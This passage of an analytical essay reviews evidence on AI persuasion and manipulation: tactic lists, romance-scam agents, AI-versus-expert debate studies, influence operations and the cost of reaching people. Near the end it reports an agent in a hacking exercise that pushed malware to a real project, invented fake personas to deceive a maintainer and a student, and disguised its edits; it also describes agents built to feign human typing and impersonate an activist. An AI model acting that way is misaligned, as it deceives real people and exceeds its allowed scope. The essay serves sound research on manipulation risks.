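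The idea that tactics aren't needed fits the other evidence fairly well. Cues in Akbulut's experiment didn't reliably predict success, and facts appear to account for much of the persuasion in political conversations. Most participants in Sabour's study also regarded the manipulative agents as helpful, including 86.8% of shoppers without the list and 78.9% with it. People who think they are getting advice from a neutral assistant may follow it without any pressure. A stranger on the telephone doesn't start with that trust and may need the tactics more.

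Further experiments could distinguish the two explanations. If prior knowledge is the reason, a list should help a weaker model that knows less about influence, and an effective but unpublished tactic should help even a strong one. If tactics contribute little, neither should make much difference, and forbidding a capable model to use them should only slightly reduce its effectiveness. Neither Sabour nor Akbulut tested these predictions. Both explanations could also be partly right, for instance if models already know the effective tactics and the remaining ones don't work.

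Either way, telling the tactics to an AI that does the talking adds little, so the argument's conclusion holds for that case. But people usually make the argument to reassure someone, and the fact that the tactics are public is a poor reason for a developer to consider the thirty pages harmless. If tactics contribute little, the pages would be just as harmless had they come from a secret archive. If the model already knew the tactics, publication matters mainly because it put them into the training data, which is hardly a reason to worry less about the model.

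In both cases, the model could already manipulate people before any research into tactics. Without the list, GPT-4o more than doubled the rate of harmful shifts in shopping decisions compared with its neutral version. An operator therefore gains very little by having such a model research tactics first, and a developer who blocks that research prevents very little. A person who reads the thirty pages and then picks up the telephone is in a different position because he hasn't learned from a vast collection of text, and none of these experiments measured what a list would do for him.

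### A list and a library

Giving an AI a list of eleven tactics in a prompt, as Sabour's experiment did, is a weak substitute for letting it research a few hundred documents. The list was the same for every user and every decision. It included no evidence about which tactics work and no guidance on when they fail or what to try next. An agent that does its own research could look for all of these.

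What an AI would gain from research depends on what it looked for. If it only found more names for flattery and urgency, the null result would probably hold, because the eleventh tactic added nothing and a fortieth probably wouldn't either. It might gain more by finding out which of two approaches works better on recently widowed people, or by reading a bank's advice to customers and avoiding everything it warns about. A model could partly guess that advice, but banks change it, and training data are always somewhat out of date.

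Research can also make an agent less effective. An agent that believes the exaggerated results in the published literature may abandon a friendly and effective manner for a technique that has a large published effect size but doesn't work. Long notes also take some of the model's attention away from what the person has just typed. The shoppers' comments about ulterior motives are weak evidence, but they suggest that an agent with a theory of persuasion may start to sound as if it is applying one.

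GPT-4o is now well behind the leading systems, and it is hard to predict whether a more capable model would gain more or less from research. A newer model has probably learned more about influence, which leaves less for research to add. But it is also better at working through a large set of documents, noticing where they conflict and applying what it finds, so it might gain more from the same library.

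A useful experiment would use a task at which the unaided agent often fails, leaving room for improvement. One group would talk to an agent given only the goal, and another to an agent that had also spent several hours reading the public record on manipulation tactics and writing its own notes. Both agents would have the same rules about lying. A third group would talk to an agent that had spent the same amount of time reading about the subject of the conversation, such as pensions, and nothing about influence. If the research on political persuasion is a good guide, this third agent would do best.

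## What systematic application adds

An agent that learns little from a manual may still be better than a person at doing what the manual describes. A fraudster who knows to build trust before asking for money still has to write to a stranger every evening, remember her dog's name and stay friendly when he is bored. "Systematic" could describe at least five parts of this work: never omitting a step, adapting to each answer, remembering a person over weeks, tailoring messages to personal traits, and trying variants and keeping what works. The evidence that an AI does these things better than a person is much stronger for some than for others.

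### Never omitting a step

Some criminal organisations already have a manual, and most of their staff are there to follow it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, in which someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Most of the insiders were low-level workers in Southeast Asian compounds, and most of those workers had survived human trafficking.

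The work has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call hook, line and sinker: finding a likely victim, building trust, and taking the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. Managers gave them detailed playbooks, dialogues to copy and paste, and lessons in providing "emotional value". They also set quotas and threatened workers who missed them. These compounds had plenty of information about tactics, but the managers' problem was getting exhausted and frightened people to apply it all day, every day.

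A language model doesn't need threats, but it doesn't follow instructions perfectly either. The scam agent that Gressel and colleagues built for an experiment sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice. By 2025, the syndicates had not handed the whole job to models. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, but mainly to polish, translate or draft messages that a worker then pasted into the chat. Insiders said trafficked labour still cost less than running a model for every conversation. Senior staff kept the sinker stage for themselves because they didn't trust other people or models with the money.

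### Adapting to each answer

A manual can't foresee what the other person will say, so its reader has to improvise quickly. The best evidence on how AI compares with people at this comes from a preprint by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June 2026 and since revised, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

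In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

The human persuaders were experienced and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals for debate, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

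| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points. An ordinary person who handed the conversation to the AI would have about 2.7 times as much effect (the uplift ratio, U), and an elite debater about 1.6 times. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none exceeded the AI's average.

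Earlier comparisons gave more mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI was at least as persuasive as people in some studies and less persuasive in others, and that context explained much of the variation. The newer result is for recent models in typed conversation with strangers, and it may not hold on the telephone, where a practised voice could matter a good deal.

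Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivers. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made some of the models write at a human pace and length. Those models' lead over the best human group, debaters who had returned for extra coaching, fell from 4.1 points to zero.

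This result counts against the claim that AI wins by adapting. The slowed models could still read each answer and adjust to it, but they did no better than people who could do the same. The AI's advantage was that it could say more in the time available. Adapting may well be necessary for persuasion, but the experiment gives no sign that the AI was better at it than a good debater.

The researchers also counted checkable factual claims. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, and not every group fits it closely. The coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation but were about as persuasive as slowed models that made about 12. Either each of the debaters' claims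 was more persuasive or they made up the difference in some other way.

Most of this was persuasion in the broad sense, and some of it may have been rational persuasion, since the researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information. But inaccurate claims were associated with persuasive effect about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was wrong. A fraudster's agent could therefore give a pensioner many plausible statements about pension rules and need only one to convince her.

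### Experts who studied the AI

The coaching came close to a test of what research adds for a human reader. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The tool was more specific than any army manual. It let them talk to the AI, read the instructions it had received, and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have said there.

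The debaters learned something from the coaching, since their messages became 19% longer and made about 50% more claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5). The AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment. (The lead of 4.6 in the table comes from a model that pools the experiments.) For these experts, studying the tactics had a U of about 1.1, while having the AI argue instead had a U of roughly 1.4 even after the coaching.

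This result supports both the argument's conclusion about research and the reply's point about application. However, no debaters returned without coaching, so practice could explain even the small gain. World-class debaters also have less to learn than novices. A clumsy fraudster might improve much more after eight hours with such a tool, though he would still be limited by human typing speed.

### Remembering a person over weeks

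Workers in scam compounds manage dozens of conversations at once, so they can forget details a victim expects them to remember, such as what she said about her late husband. A model without extra software can recall everything in the text it is given, but it can't detect that a day has passed and it never writes first.

Gressel and colleagues built their agent to get round this. Each morning, the software assembled new instructions containing the agent's invented life story, the day's agenda, summaries of all previous days and the last 20 messages. When the person stopped replying, another part of the system determined whether they had said goodnight or whether to send a friendly message. The software also split long replies into short messages, added typing errors and waited a few minutes before answering, because instant, flawless replies would have given the agent away.

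They then recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, for a supposed study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a person and the agent. Both partners followed agendas based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

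Volunteers reported more trust in the agent than in the human partners (P = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. They complied with the agent's request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human partners. One volunteer called the agent "almost addictive". When the agent forgot a name, it apologised for its forgetfulness and people believed it, so perfect memory was evidently not essential.

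Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished, so the compliance rates of 46% and 18% correspond to about ten people who installed the agent's app and four who installed the human's. The same 22 people had both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many installed both apps. On a two-sided exact test, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app, and some people want one and not the other.

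The human partners were a weak comparison too. They were university recruits with six hours of training and little personal stake in the outcome, whereas a worker in a compound may have months of practice and fear a beating. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment shows that a 2025 agent could keep up a false friendship for a week and turn it into a small favour, but not that it would outperform a professional or last for the months that many of these scams take.

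Greater trust doesn't always lead to greater compliance. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on persuasion by language models, describes experiments that varied how emotional an AI sounded, or what personality it expressed, while it asked for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what people decided to give.

### Tailoring to personal traits

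A good salesman sizes up his customers, but an AI model can tailor its message at a scale he can't, writing a different letter for each of ten thousand personalities. Researchers disagree about how much this tailoring helps.

Two studies are often cited as evidence of a gain. Matz and colleagues studied messages tailored to psychological profiles. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had the model debate people after receiving demographic facts about them. According to *Sensed but Not Told*, GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had those facts.

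Larger studies have found smaller gains from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported that instructions and further training mattered more than personalisation, in experiments with a combined sample of 76,977. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes similar work by Argyle and colleagues, in which AI-generated messages changed attitudes, but personalised messages did only modestly better than a well-written generic one.

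Much of the disagreement may come from what each study compared tailored messages with. As a made-up example, suppose a dull generic letter moves opinion by 2 points, a good generic letter by 8 and a tailored letter by 8.5. Tailoring appears to add 6.5 points compared with the dull letter, but only half a point compared with the good one. The studies that found little value in tailoring did use strong generic messages as their baseline. GPT-4's lead over human debaters doesn't isolate the value of personal facts either, because it also includes the effect of anything else GPT-4 does better than they do.

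Some of the favourable studies asked people how persuasive they found a message, which doesn't measure whether it changed their minds. Conversation may also reduce the value of a profile. Someone writing a letter has to guess what the reader cares about, but a person in a conversation will often reveal this by the third message, and a model with no profile can then use it.

Experiments with real appeals for money haven't settled whether personalisation helps. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A fraudster with an inaccurate profile of a target might therefore do better with a generic appeal.

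On this evidence, tailoring by personality or demographics adds something, but usually not much once the generic message is good.

### Trying variants and keeping what works

Someone working alone holds too few conversations to compare two approaches. The debaters in the Oxford and AISI experiments held about 20 conversations each before the coaching, and nobody told them how persuasive they had been. Organisations are better at this. Managers in the scam compounds refine their scripts, and some have begun to distribute libraries of the ChatGPT prompts that worked best.

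In the 2025 political experiments, this kind of selection raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51% through further training and up to 27% through better instructions, though both also made its claims less accurate. However, people ran those tests and decided what to keep. The experiments show that a model can improve a great deal when someone measures its results at scale, but they don't show that an agent can do all of this for itself during a campaign.

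The finding about instructions also qualifies the idea that telling a capable model the tactics adds little. A list of eleven familiar tricks made no clear difference to Sabour's agent, but giving a model the single strategy that had performed best in a large experiment did help. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models that strategy, persuading by providing information, so the AI that beat the debaters was already drawing on earlier research. The strategy is published and can be copied in one sentence. Premise 3 still holds, because an agent that found the paper would return only what it contains, but those contents would be useful to a capable model.

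The data needed to improve an agent further is harder to get. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and kept the rest private, partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on people could help someone train a more persuasive model. An operator who runs his own campaign doesn't need those transcripts, because his agent records every conversation and he knows which ones ended in a payment.

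### An agent that manipulated for its own task

The agents in these experiments had instructions to persuade or befriend someone. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at AISI, an agent began to manipulate people without any such instruction. The agents in the exercise had to find a protected piece of data in a small network AISI had built. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

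AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents acted against real people or organisations in ten runs. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious case described in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) began after Mythos 5's permitted attempts had failed. It noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It looked for the project it thought the machine was downloading, found one run by people with no connection to the test, and submitted malicious code to it.

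The code needed approval before it could do any damage. AISI reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for projects for his CV, warned that the code contained hidden malware. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student* reconstructs the exchange from archived messages and emails. The agent denied the warning from one account, then created a second, posing as a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree that the code was clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood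 by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

Inventing a second person to agree with the first is an old trick, and one security researcher told Reuters that human hackers had tried to deceive an open-source maintainer at least once before. A human impostor has to keep the characters separate and give a convincing technical answer for each before the maintainer loses patience, and the agent did all of that. According to AISI, it researched the maintainers, not how to deceive people, so blocking its access to documents about manipulation would probably have made no difference.

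This is also the clearest case so far in which the agent itself stands to gain, but it is one case under unusual conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it had to break the rules to solve the task. AISI had not told it to leave real people alone, and in August the institute couldn't say how far the agent believed it was inside a fictional test. Further analyses by AISI and Anthropic in October weakened that excuse. Constantin reports that Mythos 5 continued its attack even after learning that its targets were real. However, when Anthropic replayed the situation with newer models, it found that they began the same attack far less often.

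AISI found no real-world harm from the attempt. In the terms used by Akbulut and colleagues, there was process harm without outcome harm. The maintainer and the student could check whether the code contained malware and easily ask for a second opinion, whereas a widow who wants to know whether a man loves her has no such test.

### Whether anyone would listen without being paid

Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to pay attention. Those in the Oxford and AISI study earned about £12 an hour, and Gressel's volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. A fraudster can't count on that much attention from every target, so the effects may be much smaller outside the laboratory.

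The human persuaders had the same paid audience, so payment alone can't explain the AI's lead, but it may have helped the AI more. If the AI wins by delivering more information, its lead depends on people reading 294 words at a time. People who skim or leave would miss much of that material, and the results from the slowed models suggest the lead could then disappear.

Some experiments have measured what people do with money. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

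The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as the canvassers, although the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The June version of the preprint put the ratio at nearly three. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points.

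These results answer the suspicion that participants only told the researchers what they wanted to hear. They don't answer the objection about attention, because the donors were still paid to have the conversation and gave away money they had only just received. The petition experiments also found no sign that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A model that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act, so the debating results don't necessarily apply to fraud.

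Another reply is that some of the effect lasts. Earlier studies had followed people for one or two months after a conversation with an AI. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Even 1.9 points is hard to explain as politeness to a researcher after so long. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

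How much this fading matters depends on what the manipulator wants. A campaign to change how people vote needs its effect to last until election day, which probably means contacting voters again. A fraudster needs a pensioner to believe him only until the money is transferred.

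## What scale changes, and what limits it

A person who writes to strangers spends time on every extra letter and gets bored. AI removes most of that burden, so the number of people it could manipulate matters as well as how skilfully it does so. But reach is the number of real people who see and attend to a message, and it can stay small even when the number of messages grows enormously.

### The cost of one more message

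Producing disinformation in volume used to require a large staff. During the 2016 US election, a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its busiest, or two or three per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2024 paper. The same paper cites an estimate by Hanley and Durumeric that the number of machine-written articles rose by 474% on disinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023, compared with 57% on mainstream news sites.

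Text has become cheaper to produce since then. In a Kenyan case from Anthropic's September report, one person had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Writing in another language used to require hiring someone who spoke it, but a model can write in most major languages for about the same price.

A model reduces only part of the cost of creating a fake person. It can supply a name, a life story and instructions for a profile picture, but the account still has to get past a platform's checks. The operators of the Malaysian platform made their accounts look active for a while before using them, and kept renewing the accounts' cookies and IP addresses. A short conversation costs only a few cents, but someone has to reply.

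Lower costs can increase harm even if the messages are no more convincing. Suppose a begging letter costs £2 in labour and one recipient in 1,000 sends £500. The average return is 50p, so the fraudster loses £1.50 per letter and soon stops. If a model writes and sends the same letter for 1p, he makes 49p per letter. Anthropic describes a similar effect in hacking, where automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that previously weren't. A low response rate is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

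### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used a language model to rewrite articles. The researchers could date the change because the model had left traces in the text, including a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article.

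The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so they used earlier, busier months as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain.

The articles also covered a wider range of subjects, with a measure of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Before using a model, the site depended on a few partisan outlets whose slant it could copy. With a model to translate articles and add the slant, it could use Russian state media and mainstream American news.

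To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers surveyed 880 Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever set they read. U was therefore 2.4 for the number of articles and probably close to 1 for the persuasiveness of each article.

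Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time. The baseline was also unusual because the outlet had been copying and pasting, which was already very cheap. An outlet that had paid people to write original articles would probably have gained more.

Most of the extra articles were filler, too. They were probably meant to make the site look genuine, so that it could lend credibility to more than a dozen invented stories. One story falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Publishing 2.4 times as much filler doesn't mean that 2.4 times as many people believed the invented stories.

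### Two operations with few readers

The French case in Anthropic's report was much larger. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for audiences on six continents. Each site had its own account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles.

The agency used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, which suggests it worked for whoever was paying. Some articles may have served customers with an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who those customers were.

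Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement from real people, which suggests that almost nobody read them. Automation also left evidence that the sites were linked. On 11 September 2025, supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single account.

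A single person in the rural district of Gaibandha ran the Bangladeshi operation. This person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote a program that requested fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, all favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

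The stories were material for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, aimed at the party's rural supporters, many of whom have trouble reading. The operator asked for content simple enough that "even village people understand". A second program scheduled YouTube videos well in advance. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that they had reached a wider audience.

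Neither case shows any sign that research into manipulation mattered. The Bangladeshi stories accused opponents of being foreign agents, a technique nobody has to look up. The gain was in output, and it came from having a model write the stories, which is application uplift.

### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published and many investigators use. The scale has six categories, based on how far content travels. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. In higher categories, it has reached more platforms and a wider public. Anthropic says it couldn't rate one operation above Category Three without evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

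| Operation | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
| French agency's news sites | The network's own sites and matching X accounts | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Channels and accounts on several platforms | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM radio, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |

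The scale helps compare operations, but its categories don't measure how many people saw the content or whether they believed it. One person in Gaibandha ranks above an agency with 70 websites because that person's videos appeared in more places.

Anthropic found that most influence content drew little engagement, with state media the main exception. The Central African case depended on Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui. The investigative project All Eyes On Wagner says the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the station in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for it. In other cases, people used Claude to prepare material for the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik. The matches Anthropic found ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

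These outlets had listeners and viewers before anyone used a language model. Claude let one employee produce much more, but the baseline for reach was already high because the same station could have broadcast human-written propaganda to its audience.

Anthropic removed several of the other operations before they could build an audience, so their low engagement doesn't show how they would have done if left alone.

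### Paying for attention

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of getting voters' attention. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments with paid participants measure only acceptance.

The first two experiments tested acceptance, with more than 10,000 participants. In one, people either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college fees for undocumented immigrants or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The conversation and the video each raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the other, a newer model did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues.

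The researchers had given the chatbots advice from published studies of persuasive conversation, such as building rapport by showing vulnerability. This advice evidently wasn't enough for the chatbots to beat an advertisement, but every chatbot received it, so the experiments can't show whether it helped.

The team then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot voluntarily. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements and got 55 conversations. Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, while the total cost was $3.68. Almost 99% of the money therefore went on getting somebody to start talking. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, persuading one voter would cost $74:

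$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people $1 to talk reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting paid participants through Prolific reduced it to $48. The team estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on two assumptions.

Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements would have only 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, because viewers pay less attention, and that chatbots would keep 100% of theirs. They chose these figures as limits, and they warn that the second may be too generous. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate for advertisements from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would persuade a voter for about $7, and the chatbot would be seven to ten times as expensive.

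Later models are more persuasive, as the experiments with debaters and canvassers showed. If a new model were twice as persuasive as the ones Chen and colleagues used, its cost would fall to between $24 and $37 per voter, but it would still have to find people to talk to.

The number of people a campaign can get to talk to a chatbot is also limited. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that reached all of them would gain roughly 5,500 votes. The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues think this may be the most such advertisements could achieve, since people are more likely to respond to a university than to a political campaign.

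### A million messages, 10,000 readers

In the worked example, automation increased the fraudster's audience from 1,000 people to 1,000,000, assuming that everyone who received a message read it. In the experiment with the $1 offer, about 0.9% of the people who saw the advertisement had a conversation. If only 1% of the million messages are read, the fraudster reaches 10,000 people and, at a 2.0% success rate, deceives 200 of them. With research that raises the rate to 2.1%, he would deceive 210.

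| | 1,000 handwritten messages, all read | 1,000,000 automated messages, 1% read |
|---|---|---|
| Without research (2.0%) | 20 successes | 200 successes |
| With research (2.1%) | 21 successes | 210 successes |

Automation and research both still increase his successes, but automation now multiplies them by 10 instead of 1,000, and research adds 10 victims to the automated campaign instead of 1,000. Automation would stop helping only if people read fewer than one message in 1,000, because he would then reach no more people than he did by hand.

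The success rate might not stay at 2.0% either. It could be higher among people who read a stranger's letter to the end, since they are probably more trusting than those who delete it. But people who receive the same kind of letter every day may learn to recognise it.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered before. Influence operations have long exploited this by posting the same text many times, and a model can reword the text each time so that many different people seem to hold the same view. Ten messages to one reader might therefore be more persuasive than one, even though they reach nobody new.

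### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept all of models' laboratory results. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that whether they influence public opinion remains unclear. June's study of expert persuaders also leaves room for this doubt. According to a passage from the study quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use AI's ability to persuade.

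Campaigns struggled to change people's minds long before AI. Chen's colleague Kalla and David Broockman had earlier reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found minimal persuasive effects. Those campaigns had money, staff and lists of voters, so a shortage of written material can't have held them back.

The sceptics' best argument is that the internet already contained far more text than anyone could read, and anybody with a budget could already buy attention. Chen and colleagues quote Google's estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements would reach 42 million viewers. An operator who can suddenly write a million articles is adding to a supply of text that was never scarce. If all his rivals do the same, fewer people will probably read each article.

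This argument is strong for public opinion, where success means changing the minds of many people who already hold a view. It applies less to fraud, because the widow in Leeds may have no opinion about the stranger who writes to her, and he needs to deceive only a few people like her.

### Operations that nobody has found

One reply to the sceptics is that their evidence comes from operations that investigators caught, which may be the clumsy ones. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined an AI-driven campaign of 84 websites and found that 50 of them had at some point published fragments of the model's instructions, which a more careful operator would have removed.

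Companies such as Anthropic also see only the people who use their own models. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects serious operators to run open models on their own computers, where no company can watch them or cut them off. He wrote in January that he knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified large influence operations relying heavily on AI. Anthropic has since described nine operations among its own users.

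The sample is clearly biased, but the bias has limits. A campaign that changes millions of minds has to reach millions of people, and some of them will be journalists or researchers. A campaign that escapes notice is therefore more likely to be small or private than enormous.

The public can see a campaign's content without knowing who made it. DC Weekly had been online in its latest form since June 2021 when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. By then, members of Congress had repeated one of its stories. Hidden operations are a good reason to be less sure that AI has had little effect, but they aren't evidence that the effect has been large.

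### Close elections

Another reply is that a small effect can decide a close contest. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a chatbot campaign gained 57,000 votes across the United States, spread in proportion to population, about 3,400 of them would be in a state with 6% of the country's people.

The effects in experiments can look bigger than this. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But those points measure a shift on a preference scale, not the share of voters who switched sides, and many people can warm slightly to a candidate without voting for her.

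The arithmetic supports the reply, but it would also support a similar claim about leaflets or television. A month of YouTube advertisements would gain about 21,000 votes on Chen's cautious assumptions. In a contest that close, almost anything could have made the difference, and a candidate or a foreign government would probably have run some kind of campaign without AI.

Opponents can use the same tools. Olejnik thinks AI may decide close contests, but he expects every side to have access to it and the advantage to go to whoever uses it best. If both sides gain 3,400 votes, the result stays the same. A side that starts earlier, or that is willing to lie when its opponent isn't, could still come out ahead.

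### Conversations that need no audience

The Breakout Scale can't measure a fraud between two people. Someone who talks a pensioner out of her savings can succeed through a few good conversations without a large audience, so the sceptics' evidence about unread websites hardly applies to him.

In a political example from Anthropic's report, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement gave an AI agent access to a real activist's Telegram account and told it, in Persian, that it was now that person. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live conversations about politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, they didn't realize they were talking to an AI. The agent also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

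Anthropic put the whole operation in Category Two because its content spread mainly through the movement's own media. This is a fair measure of its publicity, but a contact who confided in the fake activist could have been in serious danger even if nothing was published. Anthropic does not report what happened to these contacts or whether the conversations changed their beliefs.

A private conversation still can't begin until the other person replies. The response to Chen's advertisements suggests that most strangers ignore unexpected messages. The operators who impersonated the activist avoided this problem because his contacts already trusted him and had a reason to reply. But their reach was limited by the number of people who knew him, and they would have needed another identity to reach many more.

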